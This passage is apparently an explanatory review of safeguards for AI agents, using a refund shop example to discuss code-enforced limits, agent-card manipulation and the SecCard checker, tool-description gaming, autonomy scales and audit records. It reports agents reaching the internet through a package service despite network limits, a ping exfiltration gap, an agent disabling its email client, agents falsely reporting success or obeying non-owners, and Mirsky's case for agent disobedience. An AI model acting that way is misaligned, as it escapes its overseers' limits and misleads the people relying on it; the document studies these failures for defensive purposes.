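The shop also can't predict exactly how a check will perform from records of the agent working without one, because a blocked agent may give up, ask for help or try something else. Ray shows that the old records may not contain enough information to estimate the check's effect.

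### Equipping an agent instead of prompting it

*Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (Peilivanidis, 2026) argues that developers should put procedures and limits into tested code instead of explaining them to a model. The model decides when to use a function and fills in its inputs. The function checks those inputs and does the work the same way each time. Developers can test the function without running a model, and nobody pays for the model to read the same instructions at every step.

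The refund shop could apply this idea by replacing its general payment tool with a function that takes only an order number and a reason. The function would look up the price, subtract earlier refunds and send anything over the limit to staff. The model could still choose the wrong order or approve a refund based on a fake photo. But it could no longer enter $1,500 instead of $150, because the function would calculate the amount.

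The paper also presents Skillware, a framework for packaging such functions, which Peilivanidis's company makes. In tests of 23 models, small models with these packages outperformed much larger models without them on complex tasks. However, the packages gave the small models finished code for those tasks. The results are a good reason to use code for fixed procedures, but they don't show whether an agent respects its permissions.

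One proposed safeguard is a Skillware function that can refuse an irreversible action unless its inputs include `confirmed: true`. As Peilivanidis describes it, the model supplies this value, so a model that has wrongly inferred approval can still supply it. The shop's runtime should instead check for the employee's decision in a record the model can't write to.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes a more cautious case for controls outside the model. It recommends treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. Better models help because they make fewer bad requests, but software should still check each important action. A person can read the rules and see why the software blocked an action. As long as enforcement stays the same, tightening a rule also can't permit something it previously blocked, whereas editing a prompt might.

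### The costs and gaps of fixed rules

A fixed rule applies even when an exception would be sensible. If a customer with an obviously broken $210 kettle complains at midnight, the refund has to wait until staff are available. The shop could raise the limit to $250, but it would also approve larger fraudulent refunds without review.

Rules enforced by software can also have gaps. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but it ran `ping`, a common network-testing command, without asking. An attacker could use `ping` to leak secret keys. The software enforced its rule, but the list of commands that needed approval was incomplete.

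An agent may also find a route that the check doesn't cover. During internal tests at OpenAI, agents that should have had restricted network access reached the internet through a shared service for downloading software packages. The restriction applied to direct connections, but the service could make requests on the agents' behalf. The refund shop would have a similar gap if it set a strict limit on `issue_refund` but no limit on a tool that issues vouchers customers can spend like cash.

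*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how an owner might decide which restrictions are worth their drawbacks. In the paper's example, a user adds a medical appointment that overlaps with a meeting. An agent that resolves calendar conflicts then emails a colleague to move the meeting and reveals the reason for the appointment.

Doshi and colleagues first list what each person could lose, such as the user's privacy or a colleague's chance to hear about a change in time, then turn these concerns into rules about information and tool calls. For example, to keep private information out of emails, they use a rule that event details are private from anyone who isn't attending, unless the user confirms otherwise. This rule is easier to enforce than a general instruction to be discreet, but it also covers harmless details that the user wouldn't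 mind sharing.

The rules can block an action, require it, allow it without confirmation or allow it only if the user confirms. The strictest option for the calendar agent would forbid all email after it has read the calendar. This would protect privacy but prevent the agent from telling anyone about a change. A looser option would let it email colleagues freely but require it to ask before writing to anyone outside the company. This would not have prevented the leak in the example, because the email went to a colleague. A third option is to hide unrelated events from the model before it writes the message, so that it can explain the new time without knowing about the appointment.

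Doshi and colleagues checked their rules in a formal model of the calendar system. An automated search found no remaining leaks and confirmed that the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people. The team had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a working agent. That software would need reliable labels showing which information is private, and the Model Context Protocol's optional hints don't provide them.

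## How well do declarations work when agents choose other agents and tools?

The refund shop can put checks around its own tools, but not around an agent that another company runs. Suppose several companies offer agents that they say can detect doctored photos. The shop's agent has to choose one based on what each company has published about its own agent, then send the chosen agent a customer's photo.

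### From card to delegated task

Under the A2A protocol, the choice goes roughly like this:

1. The shop's agent obtains the addresses of possible providers. A2A doesn't specify how, so they may come from a developer's configuration, a registry or the fixed path where a domain publishes its card.
2. Its software fetches each provider's agent card. It may also check the card's signature, a step that *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) describes as optional.
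3. The software looks for a connection whose protocol version and security requirements it can meet, and puts the card's free text in the model's context.
4. The model picks a provider.
5. The software sends the task to that provider and receives the result, which other agents may then use.

No step requires anyone to look at a card. The model chooses a provider before receiving any of that provider's work, and the shop can't take the photo back after sending it.

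Where an agent gets the addresses of other agents and tools limits how badly it can choose. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) distinguishes fixed addresses, central registries, networks in which a few large nodes help with the search, and networks with no central authority. An agent that works from a developer's short list can't pick a provider unknown to the developer, even if that provider is better.

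### What 310 public cards contained

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues had two people independently label the 310 valid cards from their scan of 36.1 million domains. The two agreed on 300 cards and discussed the other ten, which were all borderline between benign and suspicious. The final labels for all 310 were 282 benign, 27 suspicious and 1 malicious.

The card for an agent called Einstein included a claim of 94.7% accuracy and a statement that "Einstein should be the top recommendation" for anyone looking for cryptocurrency agents or blockchain analysis. The statement reads like marketing and contains none of the blunt commands found in many attacks on language models, but a model choosing a cryptocurrency agent may treat it as an instruction.

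The readers judged the text of the cards without testing the agents. A dishonest provider with a modest, consistent card would therefore have received a benign label, and a suspicious label doesn't show that an agent does harm. The study also didn't measure whether any card, including Einstein's, changed an orchestrator's choice.

### A checker that reads the card first

The same researchers built a checker, SecCard, that examines a card before the orchestrator's model reads it. The first layer rejects any card missing a field that A2A requires. The second layer combines fixed rules with a separate language model. The rules add up points for warning signs such as superlatives, invisible characters, odd web addresses and skills that don't fit the agent's stated purpose. The language model judges what the text means. It has no tools or memory, so a card that fools it can only cause a wrong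 verdict. The rules rated Einstein's card suspicious, and the language-model judges rated it malicious.

SecCard doesn't prescribe how to combine these verdicts. On the public cards, the researchers tested the language-model judge alone, treating the 28 suspicious and malicious cards as untrusted. GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 (89.3%) and 14 of the 282 benign cards (5.0%). It therefore raised 39 alarms, and the share that were right was

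> 25 / (25 + 14) = 64.1%

This is much lower than 89.3% because there were ten times as many benign cards as untrusted ones, so even a low error rate on benign cards produced many false alarms. If only 1% of cards were untrusted, about 15% of the alarms would be correct at the same two rates.

Other models made the trade-off differently. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

| Judge | Untrusted cards flagged (of 28) | Benign cards flagged (of 282) | Alarms that were right |
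|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 23 | 2 | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25 | 14 | 64.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27 | 73 | 27.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 27 | 124 | 17.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 129 | 17.8% |
| Phi-4 | 28 | 131 | 17.6% |

Haiku and Phi-4 missed nothing, but they flagged nearly half of the benign cards. A shop that rejected every flagged card would lose almost half of the providers that the readers considered acceptable. If it sent flagged cards to an employee instead, the employee would have to read about half of all cards.

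Gemini made the fewest mistakes on these cards, 7 compared with GPT-5.5's 17. But when the researchers inserted ten kinds of attack into 60 benign cards, GPT-5.5 detected 97.0% of the 600 altered cards and Gemini only 68.8%. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals, and Gemini flagged none. A shop that expects mostly clumsy marketing might reasonably prefer Gemini, while one that expects deliberate attacks would do better with GPT-5.5.

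### How much wording changes the choice

Experiments on tools give a better idea of how much a description can influence a model, because researchers can change the description without changing the tool.

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (May 2025), Faghih, Wang and colleagues gave models pairs of tools that were identical except for their descriptions. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used tools with the most effective description edits more than ten times as often as tools with the original text. The order in which the tools were listed also affected the choice. When the descriptions were the same too, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, so the researchers tested each pair in both orders.

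*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, October 2025) reported a similar effect with five competing tools. Repeatedly rewriting one tool's name and description raised its average selection rate from 20% to 82% with a DeepSeek model, but only to 34% with Llama 3.1. These figures use the best result from up to ten rounds of rewriting, so a typical edit would achieve less.

Honest improvements to a description can also have a large effect. In *From Docs to Descriptions* (February 2026), Wang, Li and colleagues took ten groups of five real MCP servers that did the same job and rewrote one server's description in each group to make it accurate, complete and concise. The model then chose that server 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if it chose evenly. Because the 20% is calculated rather than measured from the model's choices before the rewrite, the effect may have been larger or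 smaller than these figures suggest.

Models rarely choose evenly, even when nobody has tampered with the descriptions. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, published in October 2025, tested seven models on ten groups of five interchangeable tools. If a group has K tools and the model chooses tool i with frequency Pᵢ, the bias towards particular tools is

> δ = ½ × Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

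which is the share of choices that would have to move to another tool to make the split even. If a model chose one photo checker 60% of the time and four equally good ones 10% each, δ would be ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.4. The seven models averaged between 0.25 and 0.37.

The best predictor of a model's choice was how closely the tool's description matched the user's request. Promotional wording had little consistent effect, which seems to conflict with the experiments on edited descriptions. But Blankenstein and colleagues studied the ordinary descriptions of only 50 tools, while Faghih's and Sneh's teams wrote text specifically to get a tool chosen. Promotional adjectives may therefore have little effect even if carefully chosen edits have a large one.

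The effects may be smaller today, because many of the models in these studies are now old and Blankenstein and colleagues found less bias in larger models. A preference for clear descriptions is reasonable, since a model is more likely to use a well-documented tool correctly, but it does harm when a worse tool has the best description.

### Do descriptions match performance?

In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (June 2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues used an automated checker to compare tools' descriptions with their code. They found mismatches in 1,907 (9.9%) of the 19,200 tools they collected from 2,214 servers. About 35% of the servers had at least one such tool.

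In the most common mismatch, at 35.4% of cases, the description included something the code didn't do. According to its description, one tool asked the user for approval before submitting an order to a financial exchange, but its code submitted the order immediately. Another tool was described as converting PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service. Some mismatches may be deliberate, but they can also arise when a developer changes the code without updating the description, or describes an unfinished feature.

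An agent's description can be accurate but give little indication of how well the agent works. Two photo checkers can both be accurately described as looking for signs of editing, even if one catches twice as many fakes. For *AgentSearchBench*, Wu, Mammadli and colleagues (2026) collected 9,759 agents from three public marketplaces and ran 20 candidates on each of 2,952 specific tasks. A language model graded the results, and its grades closely matched human ones on a sample.

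Search methods that relied on the agents' descriptions did poorly. On average, 38% of the best method's top five suggestions were suitable when the request was a specific task, and 23% when it was a broad goal. These figures may be too low, because agents outside the 20 candidates had no test results and presumably counted as unsuitable.

In another test, the researchers used ranking methods to order 20 promising agents from best to worst. On a scale where a perfect top five scores 100, a random order scored 48 for broad goals, and GPT-5.2 scored 65 using the agents' descriptions. The descriptions helped, but an orchestrator that relied on them would often overlook the agents that performed best.

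### Which remedy fixes which failure?

A card can mislead the shop because an impostor published it, the provider exaggerated, the information is out of date or a developer made an honest mistake. The usual remedies address different parts of this problem:

| Remedy | Impersonation | Exaggeration | Staleness | Honest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed cards | Yes, if the client checks the signature against a trusted key | No | No | No |
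| Curated registry | Yes, if it confirms who each provider is | Only if it tests claims | Removes expired agents, but not necessarily old descriptions | Only if it tests claims |
| Trial tasks | No | Yes, for the tasks tried | Yes, on the day of the trial | Yes, for the tasks tried |
| Recorded performance | Only if the record belongs to a confirmed identity | Yes, for similar tasks | Gradually, as new results arrive | Yes, if the error affects results |

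**Signed cards.** A signature helps only if clients check it. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) found that the Agent Communication Protocol, an alternative to A2A, left messages open to tampering by making signatures on them optional. None of the studies here tested whether signed cards lead to better choices. Signatures probably wouldn't help the shop choose between honest photo checkers, since a poor one can sign its card as easily as a good one.

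**Curated registries.** *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) proposes a search service that removes expired, revoked and untrusted agents before returning results. This would exclude providers that have shut down or lost their approval, but not registered providers whose descriptions are out of date.

A registry could also refuse to list tools whose descriptions don't match their code, as Shi and colleagues recommend. It might need to deal with only a few developers, because 8% of the servers in their study accounted for 60% of the mismatches. The same check is harder for A2A agents because their internal workings stay private, so a registry would have to test what they do.

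**Trial tasks.** Wu and colleagues tested this remedy on 100 broad goals. A model wrote trial questions, each candidate answered them, and the ranking methods used the answers along with the descriptions. The scores for the top five agents hardly changed:

| Ranking method | Without trials | With trials |
|---|---|---|
| BGE Reranker v2 | 57.9 | 58.2 |
| Tool-Rank 8B | 60.8 | 61.7 |
| Qwen Reranker 4B | 61.0 | 61.9 |
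| GPT-5.2 | 61.3 | 59.6 |

The paper's abstract says that trials can "substantially improve ranking quality", but the results don't support that, since the gains were less than one point and GPT-5.2 did worse with trials. Trials helped more when the candidates gave clearly different answers. The shop could run a better trial by sending every provider the same few hundred old photos, including some it knows are fake, and counting the mistakes. This would take more work than asking a model to invent a few questions, but the shop could check the answers.

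**Recorded performance.** A simulation by Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, shows how much accurate information about quality could be worth. Ten simulated agents had true quality scores between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven reported their scores almost exactly, and three exaggerated by 0.35 to 0.45. Average quality depended on how the software chose an agent:

| How the software chose | Average quality |
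|---|---|
| Highest claimed score | 0.55 |
| At random | 0.68 |
| Highest true score | 0.95 |

The three agents that exaggerated made the highest claims, so they received every task when the software relied on claims. But Prakash tried 36 combinations of settings, and choosing by claims did worse than choosing at random in only 10 of them, mostly where at least 30% of the agents exaggerated by a lot. A shop shouldn't ignore providers' claims altogether if most providers are honest.

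The 0.95 is also a best case, because the simulation gave the software the agents' true quality, while real records contain errors. In a small check with three versions of Claude and ten tasks, choosing by verified quality scored 9.3 out of 10, the same as random choice, and choosing by claims scored 8.9. Ten tasks are too few to confirm the simulation.

Prakash's more practical suggestion is to label each quality score with its source: the provider's own claim, observation of past work, confirmation by a trusted third party, or an outside benchmark. Software could then give less weight to providers' claims. Agent cards have no standard field for the source, and Prakash leaves open who would confirm the scores.

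A record can mislead even if every result in it is correct. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that an agent can improve its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Suppose two photo checkers have each examined 1,000 photos:

| Provider | Easy photos judged correctly | Hard photos judged correctly | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 882 of 900 (98%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 94.2% |
| B | 196 of 200 (98%) | 640 of 800 (80%) | 83.6% |

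Agent A can have a better overall record than agent B even if B is just as good with easy photos and much better with hard ones. *AgentReputation* (2026) therefore argues for separating records by kind of task, so that an agent's skill at fixing bugs doesn't make it look good at security audits. Providers may also change their behaviour after earning a good record, so *MiniRep* (2026), which weighs the opinions of several agents in a debate, combines each agent's record with its behaviour on the current task.

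The *MIRROR* experiment described earlier is the best evidence that records improve delegation. Routing work by models' measured scores raised the success rate of the whole system. This shows that a record can help decide when to delegate, but not that it helps an agent choose between several outside providers.

### Choosing at random from a short list

Another approach is to reduce the influence of wording. Sneh and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions made models' choices more even. Blankenstein and colleagues had a small model list the tools that could do a task, then picked one at random. The list almost never included an unsuitable tool, although it left out about 11% of the suitable ones. A provider's wording can still get its tool onto the list, but better wording doesn't make a listed tool more likely to be picked.

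The tools in that experiment were interchangeable, so choosing at random didn't make the results worse. Photo checkers probably differ in quality, and a shop that always chose at random would get only average results, like the 0.68 in Prakash's simulation. But random choice could be a good way to start. If the shop spread its first few hundred photos randomly among the suitable providers and checked the results, each provider would receive a similar mix of easy and hard cases, and the shop could then send more work to those that did best. It would also have to record which photos each provider declined, because a provider could otherwise improve its score by refusing difficult ones.

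## How can an agent's autonomy be declared, and what do overseers learn from it?

When the refund shop sends a customer's photo to another company's agent, it may want to know whether a person at that company will look at the result before the agent returns it. The other company can describe its agent's access by listing the agent's tools, and the list stays accurate until someone adds or removes one. Autonomy is harder to state because it depends on the task, what is at stake and who is available to approve.

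The refund agent answers questions about deliveries without asking anyone, but it must ask before refunding $350. No staff are on duty overnight. If the runtime holds the refund until they arrive, the agent's autonomy hasn't changed. But if somebody has set the approval queue to release any request that gets no reply within four hours, so that customers don't wait, the agent can pay out $350 overnight without approval. It can do this even though it still asks and its manifest still contains `"above_max": "ask_person"`.

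A declaration can handle this variation by giving each action its own level. Shajari keeps autonomy separate from permission and defines five levels, from A0 (observe only) to A4 (act, and pass limited authority to other agents). The refund agent would be at A3 for refunds up to its $200 limit, which it issues alone, and at A2 for larger ones, which it issues after approval. If the agent only drafted requests for larger refunds and staff issued them, it would be at A1 for those.

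Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, are sceptical about governing by degrees of autonomy. They discuss an earlier proposal to track a system's decision authority, process autonomy and accountability, and to add controls when it crosses a threshold, but they think both the measurements and the thresholds are hard to put into practice. Their own framework starts from the actions an agent can carry out, such as running code or making payments. A declaration based on actions is easier to fill in, but overseers can't learn from an entry for payments the amount at which a person has to approve.

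### Two scales that share their numbers

Scales of automation are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlling undersea equipment. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) adapts the levels used for self-driving cars to agents in general. Feng and colleagues instead define each level by the role left to the user.

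| Level | Mirsky: what the agent does | Feng and colleagues: what the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Repeats a fixed sequence, like a factory arm | (No such level) |
| 1 | Supports a person's work, like a grammar checker | Operator: plans and directs the work, with help on request |
| 2 | Acts alone on well-defined sub-tasks, like a robot vacuum | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work, and can take over |
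| 3 | Acts alone in some conditions and decides when to hand back control, like a surgical robot that calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding | Consultant: gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Acts alone within constraints, and people can override it, like a warehouse robot on a fenced site | Approver: comes in only when the agent is stuck or needs a signature |
| 5 | Acts alone in all conditions | Observer: reads the logs and has an emergency switch |

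The refund agent is at level 4 on the scale by Feng and colleagues, because staff step in only to approve larger refunds. This placement treats a member of staff as the user, although Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. In the shop, that is the customer, who must not approve refunds.

The refund agent's level on Mirsky's scale is less certain, but level 2 is the safer description. The shop could claim level 4, because the $200 limit resembles the warehouse robot's fence and staff can override the agent. But from level 3 up, an agent has to decide for itself when to hand back control. The refund agent stops at $200 because of a rule, and the experiments on overconfidence suggest that it would often fail to notice that a photo was too hard for it.

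Both placements can be correct, because Feng and colleagues describe how the developer has arranged for people to be involved, while Mirsky's level 3 also requires the agent to have a particular ability. A shop that saw only "autonomy level 4" on another company's agent card couldn't tell which scale it referred to. Another scale, reproduced in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), puts collaboration between a person and an AI at level 3, whereas Feng and colleagues put it at level 2.

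Mirsky also argues that agents should sometimes disobey, as a guide dog does when its handler tells it to step in front of a car. A warehouse robot at level 4 might leave its fenced area to move explosive material away from a fire. If an agent were built this way, an overseer couldn't assume that it would always obey the constraints of its declared level.

### Certifying a level

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A developer would submit a working copy of the agent with an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent stays at or below a stated level. The outside body would run its own private tests and issue a certificate that other developers and agents could read in the agent's metadata.

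Each certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts and tools in one environment. If the refund shop connected a voucher tool, it would have to apply for renewal, although a minor change might get a quicker review.

To find an agent's level, a tester would first run it on a set of tasks without help. An agent that reached the required success rate would be at level 5. Otherwise the tester would repeat the tasks, offering approvals in the second round, advice in the third, and so on until the agent passed.

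This test doesn't fit the scale very well. Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from capability, but the test measures how much help an agent needs to succeed. Suppose a photo checker runs all day without supervision and judges a third of its photos wrongly. If it passes only when a person advises it, the test puts it at level 3, although nobody advises it in its daily work. Level 3 would be a sensible recommendation for how closely to supervise the checker, but it doesn't describe how the checker operates now. Feng and colleagues present the certificate and the test as early ideas, so there are no results from either.

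Overseers might also learn little about risk from a correct certificate. Feng and colleagues point out that a level 4 agent that needs only a simple approval to finish a dangerous task is about as risky as a level 5 agent that finishes it alone. They list users who approve requests without reading them as an open problem for designers.

### Six agents with almost unlimited access

*Agents of Chaos*, the February 2026 study of OpenClaw agents, compares agents' behaviour with Mirsky's scale. Twenty AI researchers worked with six agents for two weeks and tried to make them fail. Four agents ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine with permanent storage, an email account and access to Discord, a chat service where owners, other people and other agents could message it.

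The team did not restrict the agents' tools. The agents could run any command on their machines, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite the files that held their own instructions. A timer prompted each agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needed attention, and agents could schedule tasks for particular times.

*Agents of Chaos* places these agents at Mirsky's level 2, although their access might suggest a level near the top of the scale. They sent email, ran commands and managed files alone, but they couldn't reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when to defer to their owner. The paper describes this as the lack of a self-model that level 3 requires. An agent that gets stuck and waits doesn't reach level 3 either, because it has to monitor its own limits and start the handover itself.

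Some agents took drastic action when they lacked the means to do what someone had asked. One agent was trying to protect confidential information but had no tool for deleting email, so it disabled its whole email client without properly checking that the information was gone. It could have told its owner that it couldn't delete the message. Other agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, wasted a lot of computing resources by repeating the same actions, or damaged the systems they ran on. Some reported success when the task had failed.

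In other ways the agents did less on their own than the team had intended. They rarely used the timer to pursue a goal over several steps, and they asked for detailed instructions even when their owners had told them to act autonomously. Software bugs often stopped scheduled tasks from running. An owner who declared these agents highly autonomous from their settings would have been wrong about their initiative as well as their judgement.

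The team placed the agents at level 2 by interpretation and didn't test their level. The researchers were looking for failures, and one example is enough to show that a failure can happen. The agents sometimes handed over correctly, for instance by answering routine email themselves and passing suspicious messages to their owners. The study is therefore a good reason to test such agents before declaring them at level 3, but it doesn't show how often they fail to recognize their own limits.

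### When several agents' permissions combine

An agent can also act through other agents, with effects that its own declaration doesn't cover. Security engineers usually follow the principle of least privilege, giving each person or program only the permissions it needs. Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that this is not enough for agents, because they can combine their permissions.

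Suppose the shop splits its refund work between two agents. A complaints agent in customer service writes summaries in the order notes and can't pay anyone. A payments agent in finance reads those notes and the payment ledger, then issues refunds. Each has only the permissions it needs. But a customer can deceive the complaints agent into writing a false summary, and the payments agent may then issue a refund based on it.

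Parisel's method looks for such links in the permissions themselves, before the agents run:

1. Arrange the company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top, departments below it, and resources such as the order notes at the bottom.
2. Calculate a distance between actions on different resources. Find the lowest point in the tree that contains both resources, and let D be its depth below the top.
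3. Draw an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages, and if the largest distance between their relevant actions reaches a chosen threshold.
4. Follow the arrows from each agent and add the actions of every agent it can reach. Parisel calls the total the agent's effective autonomy.

The distance in the second step is

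> d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where F rises from 1 for ordinary resources to 2 for the most sensitive ones.

The order notes and the payment ledger are in different departments, so only the top of the tree contains both, and D = 0. If the ledger has the highest sensitivity, the distance is 2 × ½ = 1. For two resources in the same department, D = 1 and the distance can't exceed 2 × ⅛ = 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, the method leaves out links within a department but draws an arrow from the complaints agent to the payments agent. The complaints agent's effective autonomy then includes issuing refunds, even though refunds wouldn't appear in a list of its own permissions.

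The arrow is a warning about how the company has set up its permissions, not evidence that the complaints agent has ever influenced a payment. The method treats every message channel as two-way, because a reply can carry malicious instructions back to the sender. It may therefore flag many harmless pairs. The company has to choose the threshold itself. The distance doesn't measure how much harm an action can do, since reading a record and overwriting it are at distance zero from each other. Parisel illustrates the theory with an example company, so it's still unclear how well the theory would predict real incidents.

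### What developers disclose about 30 agents

The shop can map the permissions of its own agents, but an outside overseer must rely mainly on what developers publish. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each in public sources and gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries. The developers of only four agents sent substantive comments.

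| Information | Number of agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Safety document about the agent itself | 4 |
| No internal safety results disclosed | 25 |
| No information about third-party testing | 23 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |

The four agents with their own safety documents were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Many other developers relied on documents about the underlying model, which don't cover the agent's tools, memory or approval rules. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries across the index's eight safety topics. Developers may have run tests and kept the results private, so these figures measure disclosure rather than the agents' safety.

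Staufer and colleagues also placed the agents on the five-level scale defined by the user's role, and most covered a range. A single level would often be wrong for ChatGPT Agent or HubSpot's Breeze agents. ChatGPT Agent ran from level 2 to level 4, depending on the request. The Breeze agents were at levels 1 to 3 while a customer designed them, and at level 5 once an event such as a database change started them automatically. HubSpot requires approval by default, but automatically started agents can run without it.

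These levels come from documentation, websites and demonstrations. Nobody tested whether the agents behaved as their levels suggest, so an overseer should give the levels less weight than a certificate based on tests. Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, had one of the highest ratings, at levels 4 to 5. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet as an agent and no third-party testing.

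It can also be unclear who can accurately declare an agent's autonomy. When a business builds an agent on HubSpot's platform, each company knows only part of what determines its autonomy, because HubSpot can't anticipate every use and the business can't inspect the model.

### Identity, delegation and the law

Much of the official work on agents in 2026 concerns which agent acted and on whose behalf. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened its project in February with a draft paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how an agent can prove its authority to perform a specific action, and how to link that action to the person who approved it. They also ask how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do.

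The planned project would test existing identity standards on agents inside organisations and produce a practical guide. At first it would leave out agents from untrusted outside sources, so it wouldn't help the refund shop choose a stranger's photo checker.

NIST received about 650 responses, according to *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Biometric Update's report from an industry conference later in the year. NIST has since published a summary of the responses and decided to consider consumers' agents too. It was still looking for baseline requirements, including ways to tell agents from people and to establish who delegated authority to the agents. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's work on digital identity, warned against policies that exhaust people with requests for consent.

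*Trust Without Trusting* (2026) describes guidance from Singapore and a law from the European Union. Singapore's January 2026 framework for agents calls for each one to have a verifiable digital identity and a record of whose authority it acted under. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems in high-risk uses, which probably don't include a shop's refund agent. The Act doesn't use a scale of autonomy levels, so a company can meet the oversight requirement without declaring an agent's level.

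A verified identity would help the shop find out which agent issued a disputed refund. To tell whether the agent should have asked first, the shop would also need a record of the limit that applied at the time.

### Do declarations give false assurance?

Proof of identity can make an agent's output seem more reliable than it is. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) studied how orchestrators respond to the displayed identities of the agents they assign work to. The orchestrators acted on a risky response in an average of 72% of cases even when a subordinate agent contradicted it. Confirming the agents' identities made the label attached to the risky response more credible. Hiding the identities was the most consistent defence. Confirmation showed who had produced a response, but the orchestrators apparently also took it as evidence that the response was reliable.

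This supports the objection that declarations give false assurance, at least when a model reads them. The study didn't test human overseers, who may react differently. But a buyer could easily read "certified at level 4" as "safe", although the certificate that Feng and colleagues propose covers only how far the agent acts alone. Published assurances can be similarly uninformative. HubSpot names the firm that tested the security of its Breeze agents but gives no methods or results, so customers learn that a test took place but not what it found.

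Assessors can also be careless or dishonest, and a signed assessment won't show whether they were. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) recommends separating the people and agents who do the work from those who record and audit it, because evidence is weaker when one part of an organisation controls the work, the records and the audit. For example, if the refund agent could edit its own approval log, a complete set of approvals would prove little. Separation makes false records harder to produce, but an outside assessor can still depend on the developer for money or information.

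Declarations give auditors something definite to check. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* describes a case where this worked. FIOR sells software that identifies agents and blocks actions they aren't authorised to take. FIOR says the security firm NCC Group evaluated 72 claims about the product, using a method from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The published report identifies no unmet claims and one area of doubt, about accessibility. Buyers can see what the assessors examined and which version they tested. The assessment doesn't cover anything outside the 72 claims, such as whether a customer's own rules are sensible.

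In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) say that an auditor needs more than the claim and must be able to recover what the agent did, over its whole period of operation, and compare it with a policy clear enough to check. The records must also show who was responsible and be protected against tampering. They argue that nobody can hold an agent system accountable if it lacks these properties, and they propose an "Auditability Card" for agent systems.

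"Autonomy level 4" fails this test because an auditor can't compare it with a payment. "The agent gets approval from staff before every refund above $200" passes if the shop keeps suitable records. The auditor can take a random sample of larger refunds from the payment company's records and look for an employee's decision dated before each payment. If 5% of those refunds had no approval, the chance that a sample of 60 would include at least one of them is

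> 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

or about 95%. The objection about false assurance is therefore convincing for a bare level or a badge, and much less so for a specific claim that an auditor can check against records the agent doesn't control.

The auditor could also use the same records to check whether anyone had properly reviewed the requests before approving them. Suppose every refund in the sample had an approval, but the employee on duty had approved 400 requests in one shift, refused none and spent about four seconds on each. The agent would have kept to its declared limit, but the auditor would still have good reason to tell the shop that nobody was properly reviewing its larger refunds.
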